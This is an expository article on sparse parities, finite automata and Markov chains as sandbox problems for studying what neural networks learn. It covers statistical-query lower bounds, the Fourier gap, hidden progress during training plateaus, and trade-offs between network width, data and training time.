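# Sparse parities, finite automata and Markov chains as test problems for what neural networks learn

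## Why train neural networks on problems whose answers are already known?

A neural network is a large mathematical function, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights or parameters, until it fits a set of examples. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of these numbers, and it trains on trillions of words and word fragments. Nobody can write down the process that generated that text, or the best possible way to predict it. Researchers therefore have no reference solution to compare with the model's method when it gets something right, and they can't easily tell whether slow learning is due to a poor model or a hard problem.

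One response is to train small networks on problems that mathematicians already understand. Liu, Makkuva and Lee, in *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, call this set-up a sandbox, a simple abstraction in which the researcher knows and controls everything about the data. A sandbox task has a known data source, known optimal solutions and adjustable difficulty. A few lines of ordinary code can solve it perfectly, so the purpose of training a network on it is to compare the network with the known answers.

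When a problem's solutions are known, researchers can compare a trained network with them to determine which algorithm it learned. They can also find where the network fails, because they can generate any input, including kinds absent from training, along with its correct answer. And they can measure how many examples, training steps and parameters the network needs to learn the problem, then compare those numbers with the theoretical minimum for any learner.

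Edelman (2024), in the Harvard dissertation *Combinatorial Tasks as Model Systems of Deep Learning*, argues that simple training data can still lead to rich and unexpected results, and that understanding those results helps with puzzles about deep learning at large. Because the data are simple, anything surprising must come from the network or the way it was trained. The "model systems" of the title resemble the model organisms of biology, which geneticists mostly study to learn about more than the organism itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms*, a 1990 report on the Human Genome Project featured a short list of them: a bacterium, a yeast, a fruit fly, a roundworm and the mouse. The dissertation uses five tasks, including sparse parities and Markov chains, to study questions such as why a capability can appear suddenly during training and how a wider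 network helps.

Problems with known answers are also practical to study because real systems have many parts that all affect one another, as Goel writes in *Understanding Training Dynamics in Deep Learning Using Simplified Models* (2024). Simon, Kunin and colleagues make a similar point in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). A researcher can record every weight and gradient of a network, but the architecture, data, objective and learning rule interact in ways that are hard to follow. They compare solvable settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists use to build intuition for more complex systems, but they concede that each nonlinear toy model so far captures only a small part of how networks learn. The standing objection is that a small task may leave out what matters in a real one, and separate evidence is needed to show whether findings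 carry over to large language models.

### Networks and training

The simplest network used on these tasks is the multilayer perceptron. It forms many weighted sums of a list of numbers and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. Each weighted sum together with its nonlinear function is called a neuron, and a further weighted sum of the neurons' outputs gives the answer. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The nonlinear step is essential because no single weighted sum of two inputs that are each +1 or −1 has the same sign as their product in all four cases. Minsky and Papert emphasized this limitation, known as the XOR problem, in 1969, and according to Goel it turned the field away from neural networks altogether. XOR is parity on two bits, and parity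 is the oldest of these test problems.

Sequences call for other designs, such as recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with the same function at every step, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current symbol. A sequence of T symbols therefore takes T updates, one after another. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, instead processes all positions at once through a stack of L layers. Within a layer, attention lets each position collect information from others by taking a weighted average of what they hold, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The weights depend on the content, so attention can spread evenly over the whole sequence or settle on a single earlier symbol. A small perceptron then processes the result at each position separately. In language models,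 a position can usually attend only to itself and earlier positions.

A transformer typically has far fewer layers than its input has symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) mentions transformers with as few as six layers and inputs of thousands of symbols. A recurrent network can follow a thousand-step process one step at a time, but a six-layer transformer that follows it in one pass must use some other method, which is much of what makes the automaton problems interesting.

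All these networks train in about the same way. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, high for bad ones and low for good ones. The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients, and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the average loss on the batch and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Many experiments add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a cruder measure than loss, and gradient descent does not optimize it directly.

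Training batches can come from fresh samples or a fixed dataset, and the choice affects what an experiment can show. With fresh samples, the researcher generates new examples for every step and never reuses them. Memorising old examples then helps the network very little if the space of inputs is large, but each extra training step also uses more data, so one can't tell from such a run whether the network needed more steps or more data. With a fixed dataset, the network trains on the same examples repeatedly. The researcher can then change the number of steps without changing the amount of data, but the network can perform well on the training set and poorly on other examples.

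### Three tasks

In an (n, k)-sparse parity, each input is a random string of n signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The positions of those k signs are the same for every example, and the learner isn't given them. For example, if n is 6 and the relevant positions are the first, third and sixth, the string + − − + − + has the label −1, because the signs in those positions are +, − and +. Flipping any one of these three signs changes the label, whatever the other signs are.

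Anyone who knows the relevant positions can compute the label, so the only difficulty is finding them. With 40 signs and 3 relevant ones, there are 9,880 possible triples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the product over a wrong set of positions has zero correlation with the label, even if only one position is wrong, so these correlations can't guide a search from one wrong guess to a better one.

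The second task involves a semiautomaton, which has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol just read. (A full automaton adds a rule for turning states into outputs.) The parity counter, for example, has two states, *even* and *odd*. Reading 1 switches the state and reading 0 leaves it unchanged, so starting from *even*, the input 1 0 1 1 leads to *odd*, *odd*, *even*, *odd*. State tracking means producing the state after each symbol.

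Only the number of ones matters for the parity counter, but other semiautomata are sensitive to order. Liu's *Guiding machine learning design with insights from simple testbeds* uses a row of four cells in which the symbols L and R move a marker one cell left or right, unless a wall is in the way. Starting from the leftmost cell, L L R R ends in the third cell, because the wall blocks both moves to the left. L R L R uses the same symbols but ends in the second cell.

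A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. If every training sequence comes from the same chain, a network can store these transition probabilities in its weights. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) trains small transformers on an in-context Markov task, which draws new transition probabilities for every sequence. The network therefore can't rely on stored probabilities and has to estimate them from the symbols it has seen so far, without changing its weights. This is a simple case of in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from the prompt.

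A unigram strategy predicts the next symbol from how often each symbol has occurred. After the sequence A B A B A B A, it favours A, which makes up four of the seven symbols. A bigram strategy uses only the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Here the current symbol is A, and B followed it all three times before. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the estimate comes from adding one to each count, which gives B a probability of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 per cent. Because the two strategies favour different symbols, a network's predictions can show which one it is closer to.

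The three families are closely related. If every sign in a parity is relevant, so that k equals n, and we write 1 for −1 and 0 for +1, then the label is +1 exactly when the parity counter finishes in *even*. A two-state automaton can therefore compute the parity of a whole string. The network no longer has to find the relevant positions, since all of them count, but it has to carry one bit of information across a long input, where a single mistake makes every later state wrong until another mistake cancels it. Although the two tasks share most of their arithmetic, success on one is rather weak evidence of success on the other.

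An automaton becomes a Markov chain when chance chooses its transitions. If a parity counter reads coin flips instead of a given input, its states form a Markov chain, and if the coin's bias may depend on the current state, the counter can produce every two-state chain. Liu, Ash and colleagues describe semiautomata as deterministic Markov models because the current state and future inputs determine the later states, whatever happened before. In state tracking, the rule stays the same throughout training and each step has one correct state. The in-context task uses a new rule each time, and even a perfect predictor can give only probabilities. A harder variant hides the states and shows only symbols that they emit, so the learner must infer the current state as well as predict what comes next.

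### Same answers, different algorithms

Suppose a learner has seen three examples of a (4, 2)-parity whose relevant positions are the first and second:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| + + − + | +1 |
| + − + + | −1 |
| − − + − | +1 |

One program multiplies the first two signs. Another stores the three training examples and outputs +1 for any other string. Both score 100 per cent on the training data. For the new string − + − +, the first program outputs −1, which is correct, and the second outputs +1. A third program multiplies the second and fourth signs. It also fits all three examples, because the first and fourth signs happen to agree in each, but it gets the new string wrong.

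More data would soon rule out the third program, since it disagrees with the true rule on half of all strings. The lookup table can always fit its training data, because any example can be added to it, but a table for all strings of 40 signs needs about a trillion entries. For automata, Liu, Ash and colleagues note that a constant-depth network could in principle memorise the answer to every input sequence, but it would have to be exceptionally wide, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

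Testing on new strings can expose a network that has merely memorized a table of answers, but it may not show which algorithm a network has learned. Liu contrasts two ways of running the parity counter: update the state symbol by symbol, or add up the ones and check whether the total is even. Both are mathematically correct, but a network that adds up the ones must also learn which totals are even, and its perceptron layers may fit that alternating pattern only over the totals that occurred in training. In strings of 100 fair coin flips, the number of ones rarely exceeds 65. Test strings from the same source will have similar totals, so both methods will pass. Strings made up mostly of ones would distinguish them. A high test score therefore supports a claim only about the kind of inputs the test sampled. Identifying the algorithm requires either inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree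 or an examination of the network's internals.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, observed a network moving between two such solutions. They trained a perceptron with 1,000 neurons on a (40, 3)-parity, using a fixed set of 1,000 examples. With that many examples, effectively only one triple of positions fits them all. Yet the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set while its accuracy on new strings stayed near chance. Much later in training, with no new data, its accuracy on new strings jumped to 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

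Merrill and colleagues question whether the network built a simple lookup table before it found the rule. In a companion experiment, they trained a transformer on addition. Before it grokked, it already got some unseen sums right, about as many as one could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result among the training examples. That network had learned that order doesn't matter in addition, which a lookup table alone doesn't capture. The experiment used a different task and architecture, so it is indirect evidence about parity, but it is a reason not to conclude from an accuracy curve alone that a network has only memorised its training examples.

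A network can compute the parity of three signs using different algorithms. To see which neurons the parity network relied on, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. Three signs have eight possible patterns, so one design uses a separate neuron for each pattern. Another design needs only six neurons. Merrill and colleagues suspect that training found variants of these two designs, but they infer this only from the neuron counts. A network with four neurons can also compute the parity from the sum of the three signs, but none of the five runs produced one.

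## Why is a sparse parity hard to learn, and how does gradient descent find the relevant bits?

The perceptron that Merrill and colleagues trained found three relevant signs among 40, although a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it came. Suppose the relevant positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner tests positions 1, 2 and 4 instead. It multiplies the product of the guessed signs by the label and averages the result over many examples:

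(x₁x₂x₄) · (x₁x₂x₃) = x₃x₄

The signs x₁ and x₂ drop out because a sign times itself is always +1. That leaves the product of two independent coin flips, which averages zero, so the guess agrees with the label on exactly half of all strings. A guess of 7, 8 and 9 would do the same. For any two different sets, the product of their parities is the parity of the positions that belong to only one of them, which also averages zero. Functions whose product averages zero are called orthogonal.

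### Few examples, many queries

A (50, 3)-parity has 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate triples. Each noiseless example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so on average 15 examples leave 0.6 of them and 20 leave about 0.02. A computer can check all 19,600 almost instantly, but the number of candidates grows much faster than the number of examples needed to distinguish them. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, about 80 examples are nearly enough to identify the right set, but there are 2.6 × 10²³ sets to check.

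There are methods other than exhaustive search, so a claim that parities are hard to learn has to specify which methods it covers. The statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced in 1993, covers learners that work from averages. An SQ learner chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1. It then receives the function's average over the data distribution, with an error of up to a tolerance τ, instead of individual examples.

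Orthogonality limits how many parities the learner can rule out with one query. Any function of n signs is a weighted sum of parities, and each weight, called a Fourier coefficient, is the function's correlation with one parity. If the function stays between −1 and 1, its squared coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them can exceed τ in size. With τ = 0.1, one query can rule out at most 100 of the 19,600 triples. The tolerance allows the same answer for all the others, so in the worst case the learner needs 196 queries. Barak and colleagues show that, in general, a learner can solve the problem with T queries of tolerance τ only if T/τ² is at least on the order of nᵏ.

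A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries, but the averages have to be estimated from data, and an average over B examples is typically off by about 1/√B. At a tolerance of 1/140, the bound would allow a single query, because 140² is 19,600, the number of candidates. Estimating an average that precisely takes roughly 19,600 examples. The learner can make fewer queries if each is more precise, but the number of queries times the number of examples per query stays near the number of candidates. If the relevant set can have any size, there are 2ⁿ candidates, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an SQ learner then needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

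### Gaussian elimination and noisy labels

A learner with access to individual examples can do far better. Write 1 for −1 and 0 for +1, and let sᵢ be 1 if position i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The label is then

y = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ (mod 2)

The learner knows the x's and y, so every example is a linear equation in the n unknowns s₁ to sₙ. Slightly more than n random examples are enough to determine all the unknowns, as Abbe and Sandon (2018) note in *Provable limitations of deep learning*. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, solves the system in about n³ steps. For n = 1,000 that is about a billion steps, whether k is 10 or 500. The SQ bound doesn't apply because Gaussian elimination uses exact equations from single examples, which an SQ learner never has.

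This method fails on large problems when some labels are wrong. If 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, a batch of 50 equations is free of errors only about once in 200 tries, and a single false equation usually leads to a completely wrong solution. At n = 50 a program could keep drawing new batches until one worked, but at n = 500 the chance of an error-free batch is about 1 in 10²³. Averages are much less affected, because the flipped labels only multiply every correlation with the label by 0.8, and a few more examples make up for that.

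No efficient algorithm for learning noisy parities is known. For relevant sets of unrestricted size, *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the best running time as 2^(O(n/log n)), only a little better than exponential. For sparse noisy parities, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) gives it as about n^(ck) steps for some constant c below 1. This is faster than trying every set, but the exponent still grows in proportion to k, and the standard conjecture is that it must. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this conjecture. If it is true, noisy sparse parities are slow to learn with any algorithm, and the exponent in an SQ learner's running time is at most a constant factor larger than the best possible.

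### When gradient descent is an SQ learner

Each entry of a gradient is an average, over a batch, of some function of the input and the label. With large batches and limited precision, this average is the answer to a statistical query, but information about single examples can still be recovered from it when batches are small and precision is high.

Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), used this to show that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn parities of any size in polynomial time. They built a special network whose initial weights don't depend on the hidden set or the data. These weights make ordinary gradient updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, which for parities can be Gaussian elimination. The construction tolerates small errors in the gradients, but it fails when each gradient averages over a large enough batch.

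*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ of the gradients. If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If bρ² exceeds a logarithmic factor, gradient descent is no more powerful than a statistical query (SQ) learner.

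The threshold is lower because individual examples can be recovered from approximate averages. If a query has the value 0 or 1 on each of 32 examples, its average is a multiple of 1/32, so an answer that is off by less than 1/64 still gives the exact count. The method counts how many examples in a batch begin with a certain string of bits, and lengthens the string until exactly one example matches. It can then read off that example bit by bit.

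For batches of 32, the condition requires a rounding error below 1/256, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is far more precise than that. So the SQ bound does not strictly apply to typical small-batch training. But the networks that get around the bound are designed to do so, and there is no sign that ordinary networks do the same. In 2018 Abbe and Sandon trained a standard perceptron, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, on 1,000 images of a 13-by-13 grid. Each square was black with probability one half, and the label was the parity of the black squares. The network fitted its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, even though 1,000 images give far more equations than Gaussian elimination needs to solve for the 169 unknowns.

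That paper also shows that an exponentially small amount of random noise in the gradients makes gradient descent fail on parities of large random sets. Gaussian elimination would still work with that little noise in the labels. The paper's lower bounds use cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two target functions drawn at random. For parities of size k, this is one divided by the number of candidate sets, because two draws correlate only if they are identical. Abbe and Sandon conclude that noisy gradient descent fails in polynomial time once k grows with n, however slowly, and that it can succeed for fixed k. Their network for fixed k has every possible product of k signs built into its first layer, so the result does not show how a small, ordinary network could find the right product.

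### The signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues found an answer in the gradient at the very start of training. Take a single ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1, and use the loss −y·ŷ, which is low when the output ŷ agrees with the label y. The ReLU has slope 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so the gradient for weight i is

gᵢ = −average of [ y · xᵢ · M(x) ]

where M(x) is 1 if most signs in the string are positive and 0 if most are negative. If position i is relevant, y already contains xᵢ, the two cancel, and y·xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant signs. If position i is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 signs. Every entry of the gradient is therefore a Fourier coefficient of M, and relevant and irrelevant positions correspond to products of different lengths.

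The case n = 5 and k = 2, with positions 1 and 2 relevant, is small enough to count by hand. Of the 32 possible strings, only the 16 with a positive majority contribute.

| Weight | y·xᵢ | Strings with +1 | Strings with −1 | Average over all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (relevant) | x₂ | 11 | 5 | 6/32 = 3/16 |
| 3 (irrelevant) | x₁x₂x₃ | 7 | 9 | −2/32 = −1/16 |

By symmetry, weight 2 has the same gradient as weight 1, and weights 4 and 5 have the same gradient as weight 3. The gradient has size 3/16 on the relevant positions and 1/16 on the others, so a step with learning rate η raises the two relevant weights by 3η/16 and lowers the others by η/16. One ReLU neuron can't compute a parity, but we can identify the relevant positions from its first gradient.

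This difference in size, here 1/8, is the Fourier gap. It exists because a majority depends noticeably on any single sign and less on the product of three. For general odd n and even k, the relevant entries are (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the irrelevant ones. Both kinds of entry shrink as k grows, and the gap falls roughly as one over the square root of nᵏ⁻¹. At n = 51 it is about 0.055 for k = 2 and 0.0011 for k = 4. A learner needs a number of examples proportional to one over the gap squared to detect the gap through the noise of a batch average. Going from two relevant signs to four therefore multiplies that number by about 2,600, or roughly 51².

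Gradient descent doesn't beat the SQ bound. One gradient answers T = n queries at once, one per weight, each with a tolerance τ of about the size of the gap. That makes T/τ² about n × nᵏ⁻¹ = nᵏ, which is what the bound requires. The network doesn't have to go through the candidate sets one by one, but it needs a precise gradient to find the right set. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes a trade-off between precision and network size, in which the gradient of one suitable neuron can identify any k-sparse parity if it is precise enough, and a network with on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ neurons can do so with a precision that doesn't depend on n.

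The signal in this calculation vanishes when k is odd. Flipping every sign in a string reverses the majority but leaves the product of an even number of signs unchanged, so the majority and the product have zero correlation. With k = 3, for example, the relevant entries involve products of two signs and the irrelevant ones products of four, so neither contains any signal. Adding a constant, called a bias, to the neuron's sum breaks this symmetry. Barak and colleagues found that some of their set-ups failed for odd k without a bias.

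### Training runs and the case against random search

All-ones weights make the calculation easy, but networks normally start from random weights. Barak and colleagues tested 15 configurations on fresh samples. The configurations included two-layer perceptrons with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine-wave activations, and a network that multiplies k weighted sums together. The experiments used n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions.

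Every combination met a fairly lenient criterion, which was that at least 5 of 25 runs at the best of four learning rates reached 100 per cent accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. With large enough batches, training was much more reliable than the criterion required. Transformers and the narrowest perceptrons needed batches of at least 16, and the transformers also needed Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. On these small problems the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

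In most runs accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think the networks were not searching at random, although a random search would also stay near chance until it found the answer. A random search through weight settings would take time exponential in n, whatever k is, because random initial weights are extremely unlikely to be close to a sparse solution. The observed times were much shorter for small k, even though nothing in the networks favoured sparse solutions.

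The distribution of training times is stronger evidence against random search. A program that guesses one triple per step is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one. On a (50, 3)-parity, about 5,000 runs in a million would finish within 100 guesses. In a million training trials by Barak and colleagues, none finished much earlier than the median. They also trained repeatedly from the same initial weights with different random examples, and the runs took similar amounts of time. If the search depended on luck during training, those times would have varied more.

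The network is very unlikely to be learning Gaussian elimination, because it can also learn from noisy labels. A perceptron with 100 neurons learned a (50, 3)-parity even when 49 per cent of the labels were flipped at random, which would leave elimination with almost no usable equations. The same noise only shrinks the Fourier gap to 2 per cent of its original size, and about 2,500 times as many examples can compensate for that. Some runs with noisy labels stopped short of perfect accuracy, but the network still picked out the relevant signs.

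### Progress that the loss doesn't show

If the first gradient already favours the relevant weights, they should start growing immediately. With small batches, each step moves a weight by a small consistent amount, its drift, plus a much larger random amount. Over t steps, the total drift grows in proportion to t, while the random part grows only as √t. If the drift per step is one-fiftieth of the random part, the two are equal after 2,500 steps, and the drift is larger from then on.

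When Barak and colleagues plotted individual weights during training, the relevant ones grew steadily throughout the plateau. The loss fell only once these weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones. They measured this hidden progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose clearly faster during the plateau than it would have if the weights had been moving at random.

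Accuracy shows little of this progress until late, because a predicted parity is correct only if an even number of its factors are wrong. A network might, for example, multiply three weighted sums, each meant to reproduce one relevant sign. If each sum has the correct sign 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the product is correct only 50.4 per cent of the time. If each is correct 90 per cent of the time, the product is correct 75.6 per cent of the time.

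Barak and colleagues caution that a progress measure doesn't by itself show how a network finds the relevant bits. A program that checks every set of bits in a fixed order also makes steady hidden progress, since its position in the list shows how long it still has to run. Growing weights rule out a search without memory, but the case for the Fourier gap depends on the gradient calculation and on which weights grow. Plateaus also aren't universal. When the batches were large, wide perceptrons with a polynomial activation instead of ReLU improved visibly from early in training.

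### How much is proved

Barak and colleagues prove that training a two-layer ReLU perceptron succeeds when k is even, n is odd and n is large compared with k⁴. They assume that the initial weights are random signs, the width is at least on the order of 2ᵏ·k, and each batch contains at least on the order of nᵏ examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The network then reaches any chosen loss ε in a number of steps polynomial in n, the width and 1/ε.

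The proof uses an unusual training schedule in which the first step erases the first layer's initial weights through weight decay and replaces them with the gradient, so the relevant positions stand out after a single update. The first layer then stays fixed while the second learns how to combine its neurons, which is an easy problem with no bad local minima. For n = 51 and k = 4, the theorem requires a batch of nearly seven million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments used batches of at most 1,024 and often succeeded with batches of one. The theorem therefore confirms that the Fourier gap is sufficient for learning, but small-batch training remains largely unexplained. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) lowers the total number of examples to about nᵏ⁻¹ with a variant of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the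 gradient entries.

The small-batch experiments also depart from the theory at large n, where the number of steps rises faster than the power law that fits small n. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights move away from their initial values before the network has processed enough data, so later gradients no longer add to the same signal. But in one kind of network, they found that the Fourier gap grew during training, so this movement can also help.

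They could analyse the whole course of training for a simpler network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It splits the n inputs into k equal blocks, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums. The hidden set must contain exactly one position from each block. With the loss −y·ŷ, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If all weights start at 1 and k = 3, the relevant weights share a value v that obeys

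dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t)

The value v is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1. The irrelevant weights in a block of 10,000 inputs add random noise of about 100 to each sum. The error drops below 49 per cent only when v reaches about 35, at t = 0.97. Accuracy therefore stays near chance for the first 97 per cent of the training time, although v grows throughout.

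The general theorem is that, for k of at least 3, the share of training time spent above 49 per cent error approaches 1 as the blocks get longer. It assumes exact average gradients and infinitely small steps, so neither noise nor luck can cause the plateau. A companion theorem covers random batches of any size, even a single example. With m inputs per block, training takes on the order of m²ᵏ⁻¹ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is still polynomial in the input length, but the exponent is nearly twice the k of the SQ bound.

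### Why fixed features aren't enough

In these accounts, the first layer's weights have to change. Some theories of deep learning instead describe networks whose weights barely move. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, which computes a fixed list of features from the input and learns only how to weight them. The best-known version, the neural tangent kernel, has one feature for each parameter of the network.

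A short fixed list of features can't fit all sparse parities, because the parities are mutually orthogonal and D features span a space that contains at most D mutually orthogonal functions. A perceptron with 10 neurons and 50 inputs has 520 parameters if each neuron has a bias. If a model had that many fixed features instead, their best combination could account for at most 2.7 per cent of the variance in the label, averaged over the 19,600 possible triples of inputs. Barak and colleagues state a related theorem about loss. If the number of features times the squared size of the weights is too small compared with the number of candidate sets, the model does hardly better than guessing on at least one parity.

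Yet a 10-neuron ReLU perceptron did learn a (50, 3)-parity in experiments. Its neurons must have adapted to the hidden set during training, which researchers call feature learning. Fixed features could do the same only if there were about as many of them as there are candidate sets.

In deeper networks, the layers may also have to learn together. Barak and colleagues used networks whose activation function squares its input, so one layer can form products of at most two signs. A parity of four signs is uncorrelated with everything such a layer can compute, so training the first layer alone gives a gradient of exactly zero. When all the layers are trained at once, the first layer's gradient includes factors from the layers above it, which supply the longer products. With three layers and up to four relevant signs, all ten runs in each setting reached 100 per cent accuracy within 20,000 steps.

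### Hard to descend without bad local minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a problem can be hard even when the loss, viewed as a landscape over the network's weights, has no bad local minima. These are points where every small change to the weights raises the loss, although the loss is lower elsewhere. People often use them to explain failed training.

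Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, which combine inputs step by step along the branches of a tree. Each node multiplies the values it receives from its branches and takes weighted sums of the products. A node can act as a logic gate, so the network can represent the parity of any set of bits, and the SQ bound applies to it as it does to ordinary networks. They nevertheless prove that, for every target the network can represent, a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest sum of squares among all settings that give the same output. Gradient descent in infinitely small steps preserves this property of the weights if training starts with it. Even without this condition, a path along which the loss never rises leads from any setting that is not a global minimum to one with lower loss. The proof of the main theorem has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

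The difficulty can come from saddle points instead, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. For the parity of all n bits, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every weight is one half. There, the network gives both answers equal weight for every input. They prove that moving a small distance d away from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times d to the power n/2 + 1. For d = 0.1, this bound is 10⁻⁹ times the constant with 16 bits and 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant with 32 bits. The loss decreases so slowly near the saddle that gradient descent could take an extremely long time to move away from it.

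The disjoint-PolyNet has a milder version of the same geometry. Its average loss is minus the product of the k relevant weights, so near zero, changing all of them by a small amount lowers the loss only in proportion to the k-th power of that amount. The SQ bound and the saddle result still concern different kinds of difficulty. The SQ bound is about an unknown set of bits, since a programmer who knows the set can build the parity into the network, whereas the saddle is a feature of the loss landscape for one particular parity. Furman and colleagues prove that the saddle exists and how flat it is, but not that training from ordinary initial weights comes near it. They only conjecture that other hard targets produce similar saddles.

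## Can more data, a wider network and longer training replace one another?

With a fixed dataset, a researcher can vary the number of examples, the width of the network and the number of training steps independently, and see whether more of one makes up for too little of another. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) does this for sparse parities, with proofs and about 200,000 training runs.

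They begin by restating the SQ bound. Suppose a network has P parameters and trains for T steps, and noise can shift each gradient entry by up to τ. If

P · T / (τ² · δ) ≤ ½ · (number of candidate sets)

then there is a parity for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weights move exactly as they would if the data held no information about the hidden set. About 1/τ² examples are enough to estimate a gradient to within τ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound therefore says that parameters × steps × examples must exceed δ/2 times the number of candidates. The factor δ stands for luck, since a learner that only has to succeed in one run out of a hundred can manage with a hundredth of the product.

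In an exhaustive search, more of one resource can make up for less of another. A program can test the candidate sets one after another, which takes many steps, or in parallel, which takes many parameters. It can also test only a random 1 per cent of them and succeed 1 per cent of the time.

At the sizes people train, the bound is very loose. A (200, 3)-parity has 1.3 million candidate triples. A perceptron with 100 neurons has about 20,000 parameters for this problem, so with 1,000 examples the product passes the threshold after a single step. The bound can't predict how many examples such a network needs.

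### Neurons that start near the answer

A neuron can detect the relevant positions through the Fourier gap, which exists because a few signs influence a majority vote, and they influence a small vote more than a large one. A single sign has a correlation of 0.5 with the majority of three signs, but only 0.08 with the majority of 101. Detecting the weaker correlation takes about 40 times as many examples.

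In sparse initialisation, each neuron starts with s randomly chosen weights set to 1 and the others set to 0. If its s positions include all k relevant ones, which happens with probability of about (s/n)ᵏ, the neuron needs on the order of sᵏ⁻¹ examples to find them, instead of nᵏ⁻¹. With n = 1,000, k = 4 and s = 100, about one neuron in 10,000 includes all the relevant positions, and it needs roughly a thousandth of the data. A network with 50,000 neurons would have about five such neurons, while one with 100 neurons would almost certainly have none. Width therefore acts as a parallel search, because all the neurons train on the same examples and only those that start with the relevant positions have to succeed.

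Edelman and colleagues prove that this works for even k with a width of about (n/s)ᵏ and about (s/k)ᵏ⁻¹ · n² · log n examples, ignoring constants. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width doesn't depend on n, but the data grow as nᵏ⁺¹, ignoring the logarithm. If s is constant, the data grow only as n² log n, but the width grows as nᵏ. The exchange is slightly unfavourable, because making s ten times smaller multiplies the width by 10ᵏ but divides the data by only 10ᵏ⁻¹.

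Neurons can also start with fewer than k large weights. If n = 200 and k = 4, a neuron with two large weights has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of having both on relevant positions. Only two relevant positions then remain to be learned. The proof is less complete for this case because it shows that some part of the network approximately computes the parity after one step, but not that further training would select that part.

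Other methods trade data, width and training time differently. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* gives a method that uses about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, a width that depends only on k, and a number of steps that grows as log n. Because its updates use only the signs of the gradient entries, all the relevant weights move at the same speed. It also ignores entries below a threshold, so noise doesn't move the irrelevant weights. The same paper lists another method that needs only about n examples, but its width and number of steps both grow exponentially with n.

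### What the training runs found

In the main experiments, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer perceptrons with 10 to 100,000 neurons on datasets of 100 to a million examples. Each input had 50 to 300 signs, of which 3 or 4 were relevant. They ran each combination 50 times for up to 100,000 steps and counted a run as successful if its error on new inputs fell to 10 per cent or less.

Wider networks succeeded with smaller datasets and needed fewer training steps. At some dataset sizes, extra width raised the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. It almost never hurt, although a wider network can memorise more. One of the small exceptions was a drop from 98 to 96 per cent on a (100, 4)-parity, where the network had only 2,000 examples to distinguish 3.9 million candidate sets. That drop is within sampling error.

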